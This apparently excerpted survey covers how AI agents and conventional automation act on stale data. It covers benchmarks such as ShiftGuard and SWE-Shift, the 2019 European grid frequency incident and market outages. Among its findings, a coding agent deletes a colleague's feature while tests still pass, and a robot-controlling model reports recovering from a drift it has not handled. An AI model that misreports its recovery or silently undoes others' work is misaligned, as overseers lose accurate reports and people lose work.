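In TicToc nothing tells the agent that the facts have changed. Other tests give it a sign, such as a tool call that fails. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which the situation changes partway through. For example, ticket prices change while the agent is buying the cheapest flight. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent should report this. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks. The researchers also ran four models on versions without the changes, and all four did better.

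Hui and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones and found that a dominant cause of failure was continuing to act on an outdated state. Models kept calling the same tools with nearly the same inputs instead of checking what had changed. In one case, a model repeatedly tried a route that a blockage had closed. Models also misread the reason for an error, for instance by treating a legal restriction as a technical fault, or stopped after a correction without checking that it had worked.

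The researchers then trained a small model on similar tasks, which raised its score from 10.6% to 23.1%. They also edited the training examples so that the agent always worked out the cause of a failure, refreshed its information and checked the final result. The model trained on the edited examples scored only slightly higher, at 25.1%, but used 15 tool calls per task instead of 33. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on changing situations, and the edits mainly taught the model to stop retrying blindly.

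Models can also act on an old fact when the new one is already in their context, a failure that *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls state drift. In a typical case from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says that they cycle to work every day, mentions months later that they have broken a leg, and then asks for a commuting plan. The user never says that they have stopped cycling, so the model has to infer this. Across 400 such situations, the best system responded correctly 55.2% of the time. Systems often retrieved the newer fact but failed to act on it.

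*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar gap for small models that manage files. When a model acted without reasoning first, it could take an unsafe action even when the prompt gave the file's correct state or the model stated that state correctly when asked. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) notes that refreshing an agent's memory does not update a decision the agent made from the old contents. The paper proposes a system that records the version of each input used to make a plan and compares those versions with the current ones when the action is ready.

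### Old data and unsafe actions

If fresh information in the context doesn't guarantee a safe action, the software that carries out the action needs its own check. The standard check in databases gives each record a version number that goes up with every change, and refuses a write if the number has changed since the program read the record. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that this check refuses too many writes, because many changes are irrelevant to the action.

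Their test environment, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone access. For each operation, the researchers set up matched changes between the agent's reading and its action. One change makes the action unsafe, and its twin leaves it safe. They compared three guards:

- The any-change guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed.
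- The version guard blocks it if the version of the record that the agent read has changed.
- The condition guard, which they call a predicate guard, ignores versions and rechecks the facts that make the action safe.

Suppose an agent wants to promote a snapshot, which is a saved copy of data. It reads that the snapshot is at version 17, has passed validation and has not yet been promoted, and that policy allows the promotion. The condition guard rechecks all of these facts except the version, and also checks that the data is intact. The table shows what each guard does if something changes before the agent acts.

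| Change | Still safe? | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit record is updated, version becomes 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note is added elsewhere, version stays 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Without a guard, models that always went ahead acted unsafely in 41.7% of decisions. This figure largely follows from the test design, because five of the six conditions involve a fault or a change, and if half of those cases are harmful, the harmful share is 5/12. The result shows that a model can't identify the harmful cases when it sees only the old state, but not how often such cases arise in practice.

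The models' stated confidence was also no use as a warning. In the main runs, a safe decision had higher confidence than an unsafe one between 40% and 57% of the time, which is close to guessing. About 87% of the proposals fell in the highest confidence bracket. A model's confidence can reflect only what it has read, not changes that happened afterwards.

The main models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, but two larger ones, with 27 and 31 billion, did little better. One never declined to act and was unsafe in 41.7% of decisions, and the other declined 6.4% of the time and was unsafe in 38.5%.

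### What the guards block

Zheng, Long and colleagues also ran the operations on a real PostgreSQL database with scripted changes. All three guards prevented every unsafe action that the declared conditions covered. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the any-change guard wrongly blocked the action 100% of the time, the version guard 80% of the time and the condition guard never. The 80% depends on the mix of cases, because one in five harmless changes did not alter the record's version.

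The condition guard is reliable only because the database checks and acts in a single step, following one instruction that says roughly "mark this snapshot as promoted if it has passed validation and nobody has promoted it". The researchers also tried a separate check immediately before the write. When they forced a change into the gap between the check and the write, 45.5% of decisions were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, they rarely fell in the gap because it was so short, and at most 0.2% of decisions were unsafe.

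A strict guard wrongly blocks more attempts when more of the changes are harmless. In the busiest test, sixteen other programs each changed records 20 times a second while the agent thought for 0.3 seconds. The version guard wrongly blocked 4.8% of the agent's attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. At 70%, the agent safely completed 77.8% of its attempts with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the any-change guard, which also reacted to some of the test's own setup.

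If 30% of changes are harmful, the earlier rule for falling back still favors a strict guard, which blocks on every change, whenever an unsafe action is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless block. That is probably true of deleting data or granting access. The condition guard avoids this trade-off by checking whether the change is harmful.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. With no check, its test system carried out 126,000 invalid actions, 60% of the total. Stopping at every version change prevented all of them but also forced the agent to replan the 84,000 actions that were still valid. A guard that rechecked only the facts behind each decision blocked every invalid action and no valid ones. According to the paper, this guard is safe only if the system has recorded at least every fact the decision depends on.

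A limit order in a market works similarly by setting the worst price a trader will accept. Suppose an agent uses an old price to place an order for shares at no more than 50 dollars. If the price has risen to 55, the exchange won't fill the order, so the old data does no harm. If the fair price has fallen to 40, the order may go through at a bad price, because the limit doesn't protect against a fall.

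### Hazards outside the declared conditions

The condition guard has the same weakness, since it checks only what its designer listed. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested it on five hazards that its conditions left out:

- Someone starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- An approval expires before the agent grants the access it covers.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the same data.
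- Someone else starts replacing a credential, such as a password, that the agent is about to replace.
- The spare capacity runs out before the agent assigns more workers to a job.

The condition guard let the unsafe action through in all 20 trials of each of the five hazards. The version guard and the any-change guard blocked three of the hazards, because those three changed the record the agent had read. They missed the new use of the file and the lost capacity, which the database stores in other tables.

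The best argument for the version guard is that it stops some harmful actions that nobody foresaw, though it also blocks many harmless ones. A condition guard suits operations whose safety conditions are few and well understood, while a version guard may be better where a mistake would do serious harm and the list of conditions may be incomplete.

Adding a missing condition may not make an action safe. The researchers made the delete instruction check that nothing was using the file. This worked when the other program had already finished recording its use, but it failed in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped, because the database could run the check on data from before the other program finished. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock first, so that one waited for the other. Every program that can affect the condition must take this lock,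 including programs unrelated to the agent.

### Version numbers and retries

A version guard requires the version number of the data the agent read. The runtime can record this number when it fetches the data, or the model can write it into its request. In the main test, unsafe actions got through in 4.9% of decisions when the model wrote the number and in none when the runtime recorded it.

The failures occurred when models wrote the wrong version number in their requests. For example, a model might read the snapshot at version 17 but write 18. If the snapshot has meanwhile failed validation and moved to version 18, the guard finds that the numbers match and promotes the invalid snapshot. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe actions. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied the number correctly, and their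 rate of unsafe actions was at most 1.1%. Using a more careful model reduces the problem, but having the runtime keep track of the number eliminates it with almost no overhead.

What the agent does after a block depends heavily on the information the runtime returns. In a separate test where every retry would have been unsafe, the agent retried after 48.2% of blocks when the message reported only a version change and the agent could read only a possibly outdated copy of the data. Giving it the true current state reduced this rate to 26.6%. Adding that a safety condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition and its current value reduced it to 1.6%. The guard would have stopped the retries anyway, but fewer retries reduce the load on the system and the chance that an undeclared hazard gets through.

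These results come from small open models, and the same researchers wrote both the guards and the program that judged the outcomes. The case for guards doesn't depend much on model size, because no model can detect a change that happens after it last read the data. A stronger model might, however, check the data again more often and recover better.

### Results on the strongest models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested recovery in 17 coding agents, including several of the strongest systems of late 2026. Each agent starts to fix a fault in a real software project. Partway through, the researchers save its state and continue from there twice, once with no change and once with a change that matters to the task. For example, a colleague may edit the same code, or an earlier test result may no longer describe the current code. The change comes at nine different points in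 each of 120 scenarios. The table shows the four agents that did best without a change.

| Agent | Success without a change | Success with a change | Share of successes that survived the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |

All 17 agents did worse when there was a change. Every agent scored zero in the stale-evidence scenarios, where the agent must get a current result before it edits the code or declares the task finished.

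The score of zero probably overstates the weakness. An agent gets credit for a group only if it succeeds both with and without the change, or finishes before the change arrives. Huang and colleagues describe two stale-evidence scenarios in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed both even without the change. The agent must also make a fresh observation at the right moment, so it can fail even if its code is correct.

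The requirement is still reasonable because ordinary tests can miss this kind of failure. In one scenario, a colleague added a feature while the agent was working, and the agent removed it as part of its own fix, yet all 39 original tests passed. In another, the agent regained access to current evidence but edited the code without consulting it again, and the original checks still passed.

The strongest agents handled some changes better than others. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 57.3% of cases when a change affected code that its own code relied on only indirectly. It scored 20 percentage points lower when changes came at the last three change points than at the first three. Some weaker agents showed no such drop.

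Huang and colleagues also tried to help five agents, though not the three strongest. They told each agent that something had changed, then let it read the current state, and finally deleted the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised scores by 6 to 9 percentage points, but none exceeded 17.5%. Deleting the old conversation gave the largest gain for four of the five, so old results in the context seem to keep influencing a model after it has read the new ones, as in state drift. Allowing more than four million tokens (pieces of text) for the rest of the task made almost no difference.

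Strong models also act on outdated information in physical tasks. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested agents in a simulated smart home, where 15 tasks had timing requirements. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 8. Agents often scheduled an action correctly, but the device wasn't in the required state when the time came.

In a simulated building task, a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra was stacking bricks when the structure drifted by about 21 millimetres. The model dismissed this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. In another case, it noticed a drift of 4 millimetres and corrected for it once, then kept using that estimate while the drift continued. Opus 5 reported that it had recovered from a shift of about 70 millimetres, but planned to place the next brick where the supports used to be. These are individual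 cases from a small test, but they show a limit of the guards. A database can refuse an action when a record has changed, but the agent has no version number to check for a brick, so it has to measure the brick's position again before each placement.

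## What failures in power grids show

In January 2019, a failed telecom line froze a reading used by a controller that helps balance the European grid. The frozen reading was plausible, but the real value moved away from it, and nobody corrected it for 44 hours. Few experiments test this kind of failure. Like nearly all of the grid record, this case concerns conventional automation, which follows fixed formulas under human supervision.

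### How a controller balances a grid

The grid of continental Europe runs at one frequency, normally 50 Hz. If consumption exceeds generation anywhere, the frequency falls everywhere. Some power stations and batteries measure the frequency locally and respond within seconds, which stops the fall but doesn't reverse it. Slower automatic controllers then bring the frequency back to 50 Hz. Each one looks after a single area, usually a country or part of one, and sends new output targets to generators every few seconds. (North American operators call this automatic generation control.) The controller acts on the area control error:

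error = (measured exports − scheduled exports) + K × (frequency − 50)

K is the power that the area's fast response supplies, in megawatts per hertz of frequency deviation. A negative error means the area is generating too little, so the controller raises output.

Suppose K is 5,000 MW per Hz, the schedule is to export 1,000 MW, and the frequency is 49.98 Hz. If the area exports only 900 MW, the error is −100 − 100 = −200 MW, and the controller adds 200 MW. If it exports 1,100 MW, its fast response is sending an extra 100 MW to a neighbour that is short of power. The two terms then cancel, so the controller adds nothing. The area that caused a shortage is therefore the one that corrects it, provided that the measured exports are right.

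### Forty-four hours on a frozen reading

At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a telecom line failed between two substations, St. Peter in Austria and Simbach in Germany. The line sent TenneT, which runs one of Germany's control areas, the measured flows on four cross-border power lines. Those four lines were exporting 723 megawatts (MW) to Austria at the time. The equipment sent a value only when it changed, so the lack of new values after the failure looked like a steady flow. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations*, TenneT's controller kept using the 723 MW figure.

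Wind output then fell to 4 GW, and the real flow on the four lines reversed, reaching imports of up to 330 MW. The controller was now counting as much as 1,053 MW of exports that didn't exist, so it treated them as a surplus and lowered generation until the calculated error was zero. This left the area about 1,000 MW short, while TenneT's control room showed it as balanced. TenneT also passed the frozen values to Amprion, which calculates the balance for all of Germany, so the national figure was wrong too.

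The controller took two values for each line so that a fault in one would show up as a difference, but both values were copies of the same reading. The result was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent inputs at once. The two values agreed perfectly the whole time, which could itself have been a warning, because real meters each have their own small errors and almost never agree perfectly.

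### Does the size fit?

ENTSO-E gives the combined K of all the areas as roughly 30,000 MW per Hz. A shortage of 1,053 MW should therefore lower the frequency by about 35 millihertz (mHz).

The grid's clocks provide a check on this because they fall behind when the frequency is low. They lost 28 seconds between 10:00 and 21:00 on 10 January, an average shift of 35 mHz. The exact match is partly luck, because 1,053 MW was the largest error and some short evening dips also slowed the clocks. Over the full 44 hours the clocks lost 70 seconds, an average shift of 22 mHz. That corresponds to about 660 MW, a reasonable average for an error that began at zero and peaked near 1,000 MW.

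ENTSO-E reports larger deviations, averaging about 30 mHz and reaching 60 mHz on the evening of 10 January. A shift of 60 mHz needs a shortage of about 1,800 MW, and the frozen reading accounts for only a little over half of that. With the investigation's lower K of 27,000 MW per Hz, it accounts for about two-thirds. A long-standing shortfall averaging 83 MW in the control block of Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro adds only 3 mHz. The operators concluded that the measurement failure was the only cause of the lasting deviation, but the arithmetic suggests that other areas were also somewhat short that evening.

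### The evening dip

A steady shift of 35 mHz uses up reserves, though it does no damage by itself. The continental grid has about 3,000 MW of fast response, which is fully active at a deviation of 200 mHz, so a 35 mHz shift keeps over 500 MW of it constantly in use. Some of this comes from batteries and pumped-storage plants, which can run out of energy.

European frequency also dips on ordinary evenings. Traders buy and sell power in hourly blocks, so many power stations change their output abruptly on the hour, while consumption changes smoothly. These dips usually last 15 to 20 minutes. At 21:00 on 10 January the schedules changed sharply, by 3.3 GW for France alone, and at 21:02 the frequency reached 49.808 Hz. This was the largest deviation on the continental grid since 2006. An automatic scheme in France cut off industrial customers who had agreed to this, removing 1,250 MW of demand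 within 5 seconds and 1,700 MW within 30. The frequency recovered quickly.

The dip accounted for most of the fall. Without the lasting deviation, the frequency would still have dropped to about 49.84–49.87 Hz. But the operators had less margin than they knew. Nearly all the fast reserve was active, and another large disturbance could have forced them to cut off more customers. When the frequency was at its lowest, Germany's true control error was about −1,600 MW, and the figure on its operators' screens understated the shortage by up to 1,000 MW.

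### Why the telephone checks found nothing

Amprion noticed the low frequency at about 10:00 on 10 January, more than 20 hours after the line failed. Amprion and Swissgrid then added up the control errors of all areas. One area's exports are another's imports, so the flow terms cancel in the total, leaving only the combined K multiplied by the frequency deviation. With the frequency low, the total should have been strongly negative. It was slightly positive, so at least one area was using wrong data, but they couldn't tell which from the total.

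At 17:00 Amprion asked TenneT to check its controller. TenneT's staff compared the first and second values for each line and found them identical. At 23:00 they phoned every neighbouring operator and compared cross-border flows, which also matched. The figures they read out came from other, working measuring points, such as Simbach. TenneT's state estimation also used these readings, so the company had the correct flows in one system while its controller used the wrong ones.

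At 08:00 the next morning, TenneT began comparing the controller's actual inputs with the flows in its other system, and by 09:37 it had found and corrected the fault. A program could have made this comparison continuously. A useful check tests the value that the controller acts on, at the point where the controller receives it. The same applies to any agent that keeps its own copy of data that people see elsewhere.

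After this event, operators added the frozen-value and clock-deviation alarms described earlier.

### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003 involved missing information more than wrong information. The US-Canadian task force that investigated it found failures in two monitoring systems at different organisations.

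The first was the state estimator at the Midwest grid coordinator, MISO. It had no up-to-date status for a line that had disconnected, so its calculations no longer matched the readings. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on. MISO had no effective state estimator for most of that afternoon.

The second was the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, which stalled at 14:14 without alerting the operators. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the utility's high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. The control room received no alarms, and its operators discounted telephone calls reporting trouble because their screens showed nothing wrong. Shortly after 16:05 another major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

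An alarm system that reports only problems has the same weakness as a sensor that reports only changes, because it is silent both when it fails and when it has nothing to report. A heartbeat from the alarm software would have exposed the fault. Overgrown trees and existing strain on the grid also contributed to the blackout, but the software failure deprived the operators of over an hour in which they could have reduced the load on the remaining lines.

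### The Florida oscillation

On 11 January 2019, one bad input at a power station in Florida made power flows swing across the whole eastern grid of North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated.

To protect against a sudden loss of load, the plant's steam turbine had a function that compared its mechanical power with the generator's electrical output and closed steam valves if the output was much too low. A faulty voltage measurement made the output appear lower than it was. The valves closed and reopened about every four seconds, and the plant's output swung by around 200 MW. The eastern grid naturally swings at close to this frequency, so the disturbance spread readily, and power flows in New England swung by about 50 MW. The oscillation lasted about 18 minutes, until the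 plant's staff took the unit out of service.

TenneT's controller did its damage through a small error that lasted nearly two days. The Florida plant acted on its bad input within seconds, too fast for people to intervene between swings. Operators in distant control rooms could see the oscillation but had trouble finding its source. The Florida failure also shows that a protective function can cause harm if it relies on a single measurement.

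### How often control-centre systems fail

Control rooms depend on an energy management system (EMS), the software that collects readings, estimates the state of the grid and sends commands. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 reported EMS failures in North America in 2024, up from 33 in 2023. In 27 of them, a control centre completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. From 2020 to 2024, the average outage lasted 77 minutes. NERC puts availability at 99.992%, or about 42 minutes of outage a year for one system. None of the 2024 failures led to a loss of generation, power lines or supply to customers.

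Regional figures for 2025 are similar. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* lists five failures averaging about 79 minutes. The regional assessment in the North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026) lists four in the Midwest, averaging 84 minutes, all during or shortly after routine maintenance.

The most detailed account of causes is NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), which covers 220 failures. Nearly half involved the state estimator or the program that uses its results to predict the effect of losing a line or generator. Another 35% involved the basic system for collecting readings and sending commands. Analysts identified a root cause in 135 cases and attributed about half of these to management and organisation, such as poor planning of changes, and 27% to design. Inadequate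 communication paths contributed 69 times, software failures 56 times and poor data quality 39 times. Errors that operators couldn't detect, mostly for lack of an alarm, contributed in 36 cases. Some alarm systems, for example, didn't cover stale readings.

Several of these failures resemble TenneT's copied reading. A utility may buy data links from two telecom companies, but both links may pass through the same hub. In 2024 some control centres had operators at one site and servers at another, with a single connection between them. When that connection failed, in some cases because a software licence had expired, the operators lost their view of the grid even though the servers were still working. After a failure of this kind, PJM recommended placing operations staff at the same site as the servers.

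### What the reports leave out

These counts include only failures that someone noticed and that lasted at least 30 continuous minutes. ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026), from the Texas grid operator, still contains this reporting threshold. The true number of failures is therefore higher, and their typical length shorter, than the figures suggest.

Changes in reporting rules also distort the trend. Reported failures fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020, but from April 2019 a revised US standard required reports only for a complete loss of monitoring or control. NERC found that many utilities then stopped reporting partial losses. Several Canadian provinces hadn't adopted the revision. Over the same period, reports from Canada's regional coordinators rose from 4 to 9, while those from US coordinators fell from 8 to 2. Much of the decline was therefore probably due to the change in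 reporting, although better technical support also shortened some outages to less than 30 minutes.

The absence of blackouts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Forty-two outages of 77 minutes add up to about 54 hours, or 0.6% of a year. A serious disturbance somewhere on the continent would be unlikely to coincide with an outage at the control centre that had to deal with it. The January 2019 fault also looked harmless until the evening dip.

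The biggest gap in incident reports is frozen readings that nobody finds. TenneT's error was large enough to shift the grid frequency across a continent, and operators still took most of a day to notice. An error of 100 MW would shift the frequency by about 3 mHz, which is too small to stand out from normal variation. Investigators also have no reason to write up cases where a check rejected a bad value and nothing happened, or where it rejected a good one. Incident reports therefore can't supply the detection and false-alarm rates that a designer needs.

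### What grid automation does with bad data

When a grid system does detect a bad input, it has four main responses, and each has a different cost.

Suspending automatic control leaves the generators at their last targets while the fast local response continues. This prevents the controller from making things worse, but nobody corrects the area's imbalance. If a forecast is wrong by 900 MW during the suspension, the frequency shifts by about 30 mHz, and power stations in other areas make up the difference. A short suspension does little harm on a large grid, but a long one, or several at once, uses up the shared reserves much as TenneT's fault did.

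Holding the last value keeps the controller running, but the error grows with time. The flow on TenneT's four lines changed by 1,053 MW. If it had changed evenly over 24 hours, the error would have grown by about 44 MW an hour, so a value held for ten minutes would have been off by only about 7 MW. A hold is therefore reasonable if the system marks the value as old and sets a time limit. TenneT's controller did neither, because nothing had detected that the readings had stopped.

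A substitute value can work for longer. In an example from NERC, a neighbouring utility's data shows a generator with an impossible 3,000 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage. Such a value can stop a state estimator from reaching a solution. NERC recommends that the software exclude it and use the last good reading, the generator's limit or a figure calculated from surrounding measurements instead. The calculated figure is usually best because it stays current. State estimators tolerate gaps well when they have enough other readings. Texas RE reports that in Texas in 2025, the availability of the readings most critical to the estimator was 92.4%, yet the estimator reached a solution more than 99.98% of the time.

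Substituting a value can hide the fault because the display still looks complete, and the substitute may depend on the same failed source. Leaving the value out can be worse. On a cross-border line, this amounts to assuming a flow of zero, which would have created an immediate error of 723 MW on 9 January.

The last response is to hand over to the operators. ENTSO-E explains that when operators on European grids receive an alarm about an implausible flow, they can replace the value or deactivate it. People can use knowledge that the software lacks, but they are slow, and the same fault can mislead them. TenneT's staff took more than 16 hours to find the fault after Amprion asked them to check the controller, and FirstEnergy's operators trusted screens that had stopped showing alarms.

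Operators can reduce the danger without knowing the cause. In the early hours of 11 January, five of Europe's grid operators agreed to add 200 MW each if the frequency fell sharply again. The combined 1,000 MW would roughly have cancelled TenneT's error. The evening before, Serbia's operator had seen the low frequency and kept a 300 MW pumped-storage unit generating instead of disconnecting it as planned.

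## What failures in financial markets show

A trading firm that acts on an old price loses money directly to traders with newer ones, whereas a grid controller that acts on an old reading affects everyone connected to the grid. The firm therefore has a strong reason to withdraw whenever it doubts its data. The worst market failures have happened when many firms withdrew at once. Nearly all the evidence from markets concerns conventional trading programs, which follow fixed rules much faster than people can.

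### The cost of an old quote

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell a share, and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose a share is worth $100 and the firm's program offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01. It earns about a cent per share from ordinary customers. If the price rises to $100.05 and the program's data is late, a faster trader buys at the old price of $100.01 and the program loses four cents per share.

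The typical price change grows with the square root of time. If a share's annual volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) is 20%, and a year has about 5.9 million seconds of trading, the typical change in one second is 20% divided by the square root of 5.9 million, which is 0.0082%, or 0.8 cents on this share. Over 100 seconds it is ten times as large.

| Age of price | Typical price change | Chance that the quote is mispriced | Average loss per share to a trader who knows the current price |
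|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.8 cents | 22% | 0.1 cents |
| 4 seconds | 1.6 cents | 54% | 0.5 cents |
| 25 seconds | 4.1 cents | 81% | 2.4 cents |
| 100 seconds | 8.2 cents | 90% | 5.6 cents |

The program's two quotes are mispriced when the true price lies outside them, which lets someone profit. After about eight seconds, the program's average loss to one well-informed trader equals the cent it earns from one ordinary customer.

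The program can protect itself by widening its quotes as the data ages. To keep the chance of mispricing at 22%, it has to quote 2 cents either side of its last price after 4 seconds, 5 cents after 25 seconds and 10 cents after 100 seconds. Eventually the quotes are too wide to attract anyone, and the program may as well cancel them. This happens much sooner in a turbulent market. If volatility is five times as high, a price error that took 100 seconds to build up takes only 4. These figures are based on smooth price movements, so they understate the danger of sudden news.

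Many exchanges offer to cancel a firm's orders automatically if its connection drops and it can't cancel them itself. This doesn't help when the order connection still works but the incoming prices have frozen.

### The pauses of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated jointly and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

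The trouble began in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As prices fell, high-frequency firms passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Volume soared, so the program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. The program's volume data was fresh and accurate but was no longer a good guide to how much the market could absorb.

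The fall then spread to individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved beyond set limits, so that staff could check what was happening. The firms told the investigators they had considered whether the price moves came from bad data, whether they had reached their risk limits and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Quotes from the New York Stock Exchange were in fact reaching the consolidated feed with delays of several seconds or more. The investigators didn't think these delays were the main cause of the fall, but uncertainty about data affected what firms did.

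Some firms resumed with wider quotes or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely. Sell orders were then matched with placeholder quotes, which market makers had set at absurd prices to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60% away from their values minutes earlier. Shares in Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, briefly sold for one cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

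Each pause was a reasonable check by a single firm, but all the firms were watching the same falling prices. If ten firms each pause 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten are paused at a given moment is one in ten billion. If they all pause on the same signal, the chance is 10%. The pauses worked like a common-cause failure, even though every firm's system did what its designers intended.

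A pause imposed by the exchange itself had already helped the futures market. At 2:45:28 p.m., CME, the Chicago exchange where the futures trade, automatically stopped trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then recovered. Nobody could trade at a bad price during this pause, whereas the firms' separate pauses left the market open with hardly anyone quoting.

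CME Group (2010) reports that it cancelled no trades in share-index futures that day. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's records of who traded, found that high-frequency traders in those futures behaved as they had on the three previous days, holding small positions and trading large volumes. It concluded that they didn't cause the crash. But because they didn't usually hold large positions, they couldn't absorb the selling.

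### The feed failure of 22 August 2013

In August 2013, the central processor that combines quotes for all Nasdaq-listed shares stopped sending them out. TechCentral.ie's *Nasdaq "connectivity issue" causes trading problems* reports that Nasdaq halted trading in all of these shares at 12:14 p.m., and trading didn't resume until after 3:10 p.m.

Repeated attempts to reconnect after a fault helped cause the breakdown, according to Nasdaq's explanation in WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst*. A rival exchange, NYSE Arca, connected to the processor and disconnected more than 20 times, and each attempt brought a burst of quotes, some with the wrong share symbols. The bursts exceeded 26,000 messages per second on each port, while Nasdaq had tested the processor for 10,000 and Arca's normal peak was under 1,000. The overload exposed a software flaw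 that stopped the backup from taking over. NYSE declined to comment on Nasdaq's account. Programs that reconnect after a fault can avoid such overloads by waiting longer after each failed attempt.

Bob Greifeld, then Nasdaq's chief executive, explained the halt in an interview quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading (2013). Professional traders had direct feeds from each exchange, while ordinary investors relied on the feed that had failed. A high-frequency firm with direct feeds had good data and no reason of its own to stop trading. The halt protected the people who would have traded against such a firm with missing or outdated prices.

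The halt also lasted much longer than the fault. NASDAQ OMX, the company that ran the exchange, fixed the feed within 30 minutes and spent the rest of the halt arranging the reopening with other exchanges, regulators and trading firms. eWeek's *NASDAQ Trading Halted by Technical Issue* describes Nasdaq's plan to clear all stale quotes from the processor before trading began, and then to allow five minutes in which firms could post quotes but not trade. Those steps account for only a small part of the delay. Most of it came from having to get many organisations ready at the same time, which a single firm that has paused doesn't have to do.

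Other markets made their own decisions. MIAX, an options exchange, stopped trading options on Nasdaq-listed shares at 12:26 p.m., twelve minutes after Nasdaq's halt, and kept its other options open, according to its *Technical Alert* (2013).

A smaller failure followed two weeks later. On 4 September, one of the feed's six quote channels failed, according to NASDAQ OMX (2013), but this time there was no market-wide halt. The South China Morning Post's *Glitch hits Nasdaq system at center of trading outage* reports that the channel was down from 11:35 to 11:41 a.m. for symbols from PC to SPZ, and that another exchange operator, Direct Edge, halted trading from 11:43 to 11:48 in symbols from PBCP to ZZZZ. The halt began two minutes after the feed had recovered and covered many shares that the fault hadn't affected. A fallback this late gives no protection during the fault and then interrupts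 trading on good data.

### Ten hours without futures prices

Late on 27 November 2025, US time, the cooling failed at a data centre near Chicago that houses CME's trading systems. CME halted futures and options trading, and most of these markets stayed shut for over ten hours. Futures prices are often the main reference for pricing other assets, so the outage removed an input that firms around the world relied on.

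Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, describe how the outage looked to traders. An oil trader in Singapore thought CME's first notice was a hoax because prices were still streaming in, but the screen froze a few minutes later. A trader in London blamed his own Wi-Fi. In both cases, the screen alone was a poor guide to what had failed.

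CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it, because it had information that the outage would be short. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) traces the fault to data centre staff who hadn't followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME said the first repair attempts made things worse. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that the data centre first told clients of problems at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on 27 November, over 16 hours before the halt.

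CME's decision to wait made sense if the repair would be quicker than the switch, but the estimate of the repair time was wrong. Waiting no longer than the switch would take limits the damage from such errors. If switching takes three hours, an exchange that follows this rule is down for at most six hours, twice as long as if it had switched immediately. If the repair takes less than three hours, the exchange avoids an unnecessary move. The rule does not account for the work CME's customers would have had to do to connect to the other site.

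Chepkova (2025) reports in *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’* that during the outage the brokers Saxo Bank, XTB and eToro stopped trading in a range of products based on US share indices, government bonds and commodities. CMC Markets kept quoting prices, in some cases from its own data and calculations, and also supplied them to other brokers. Its head of Asia and the Middle East said the firm was taking "a lot of unnecessary risk".

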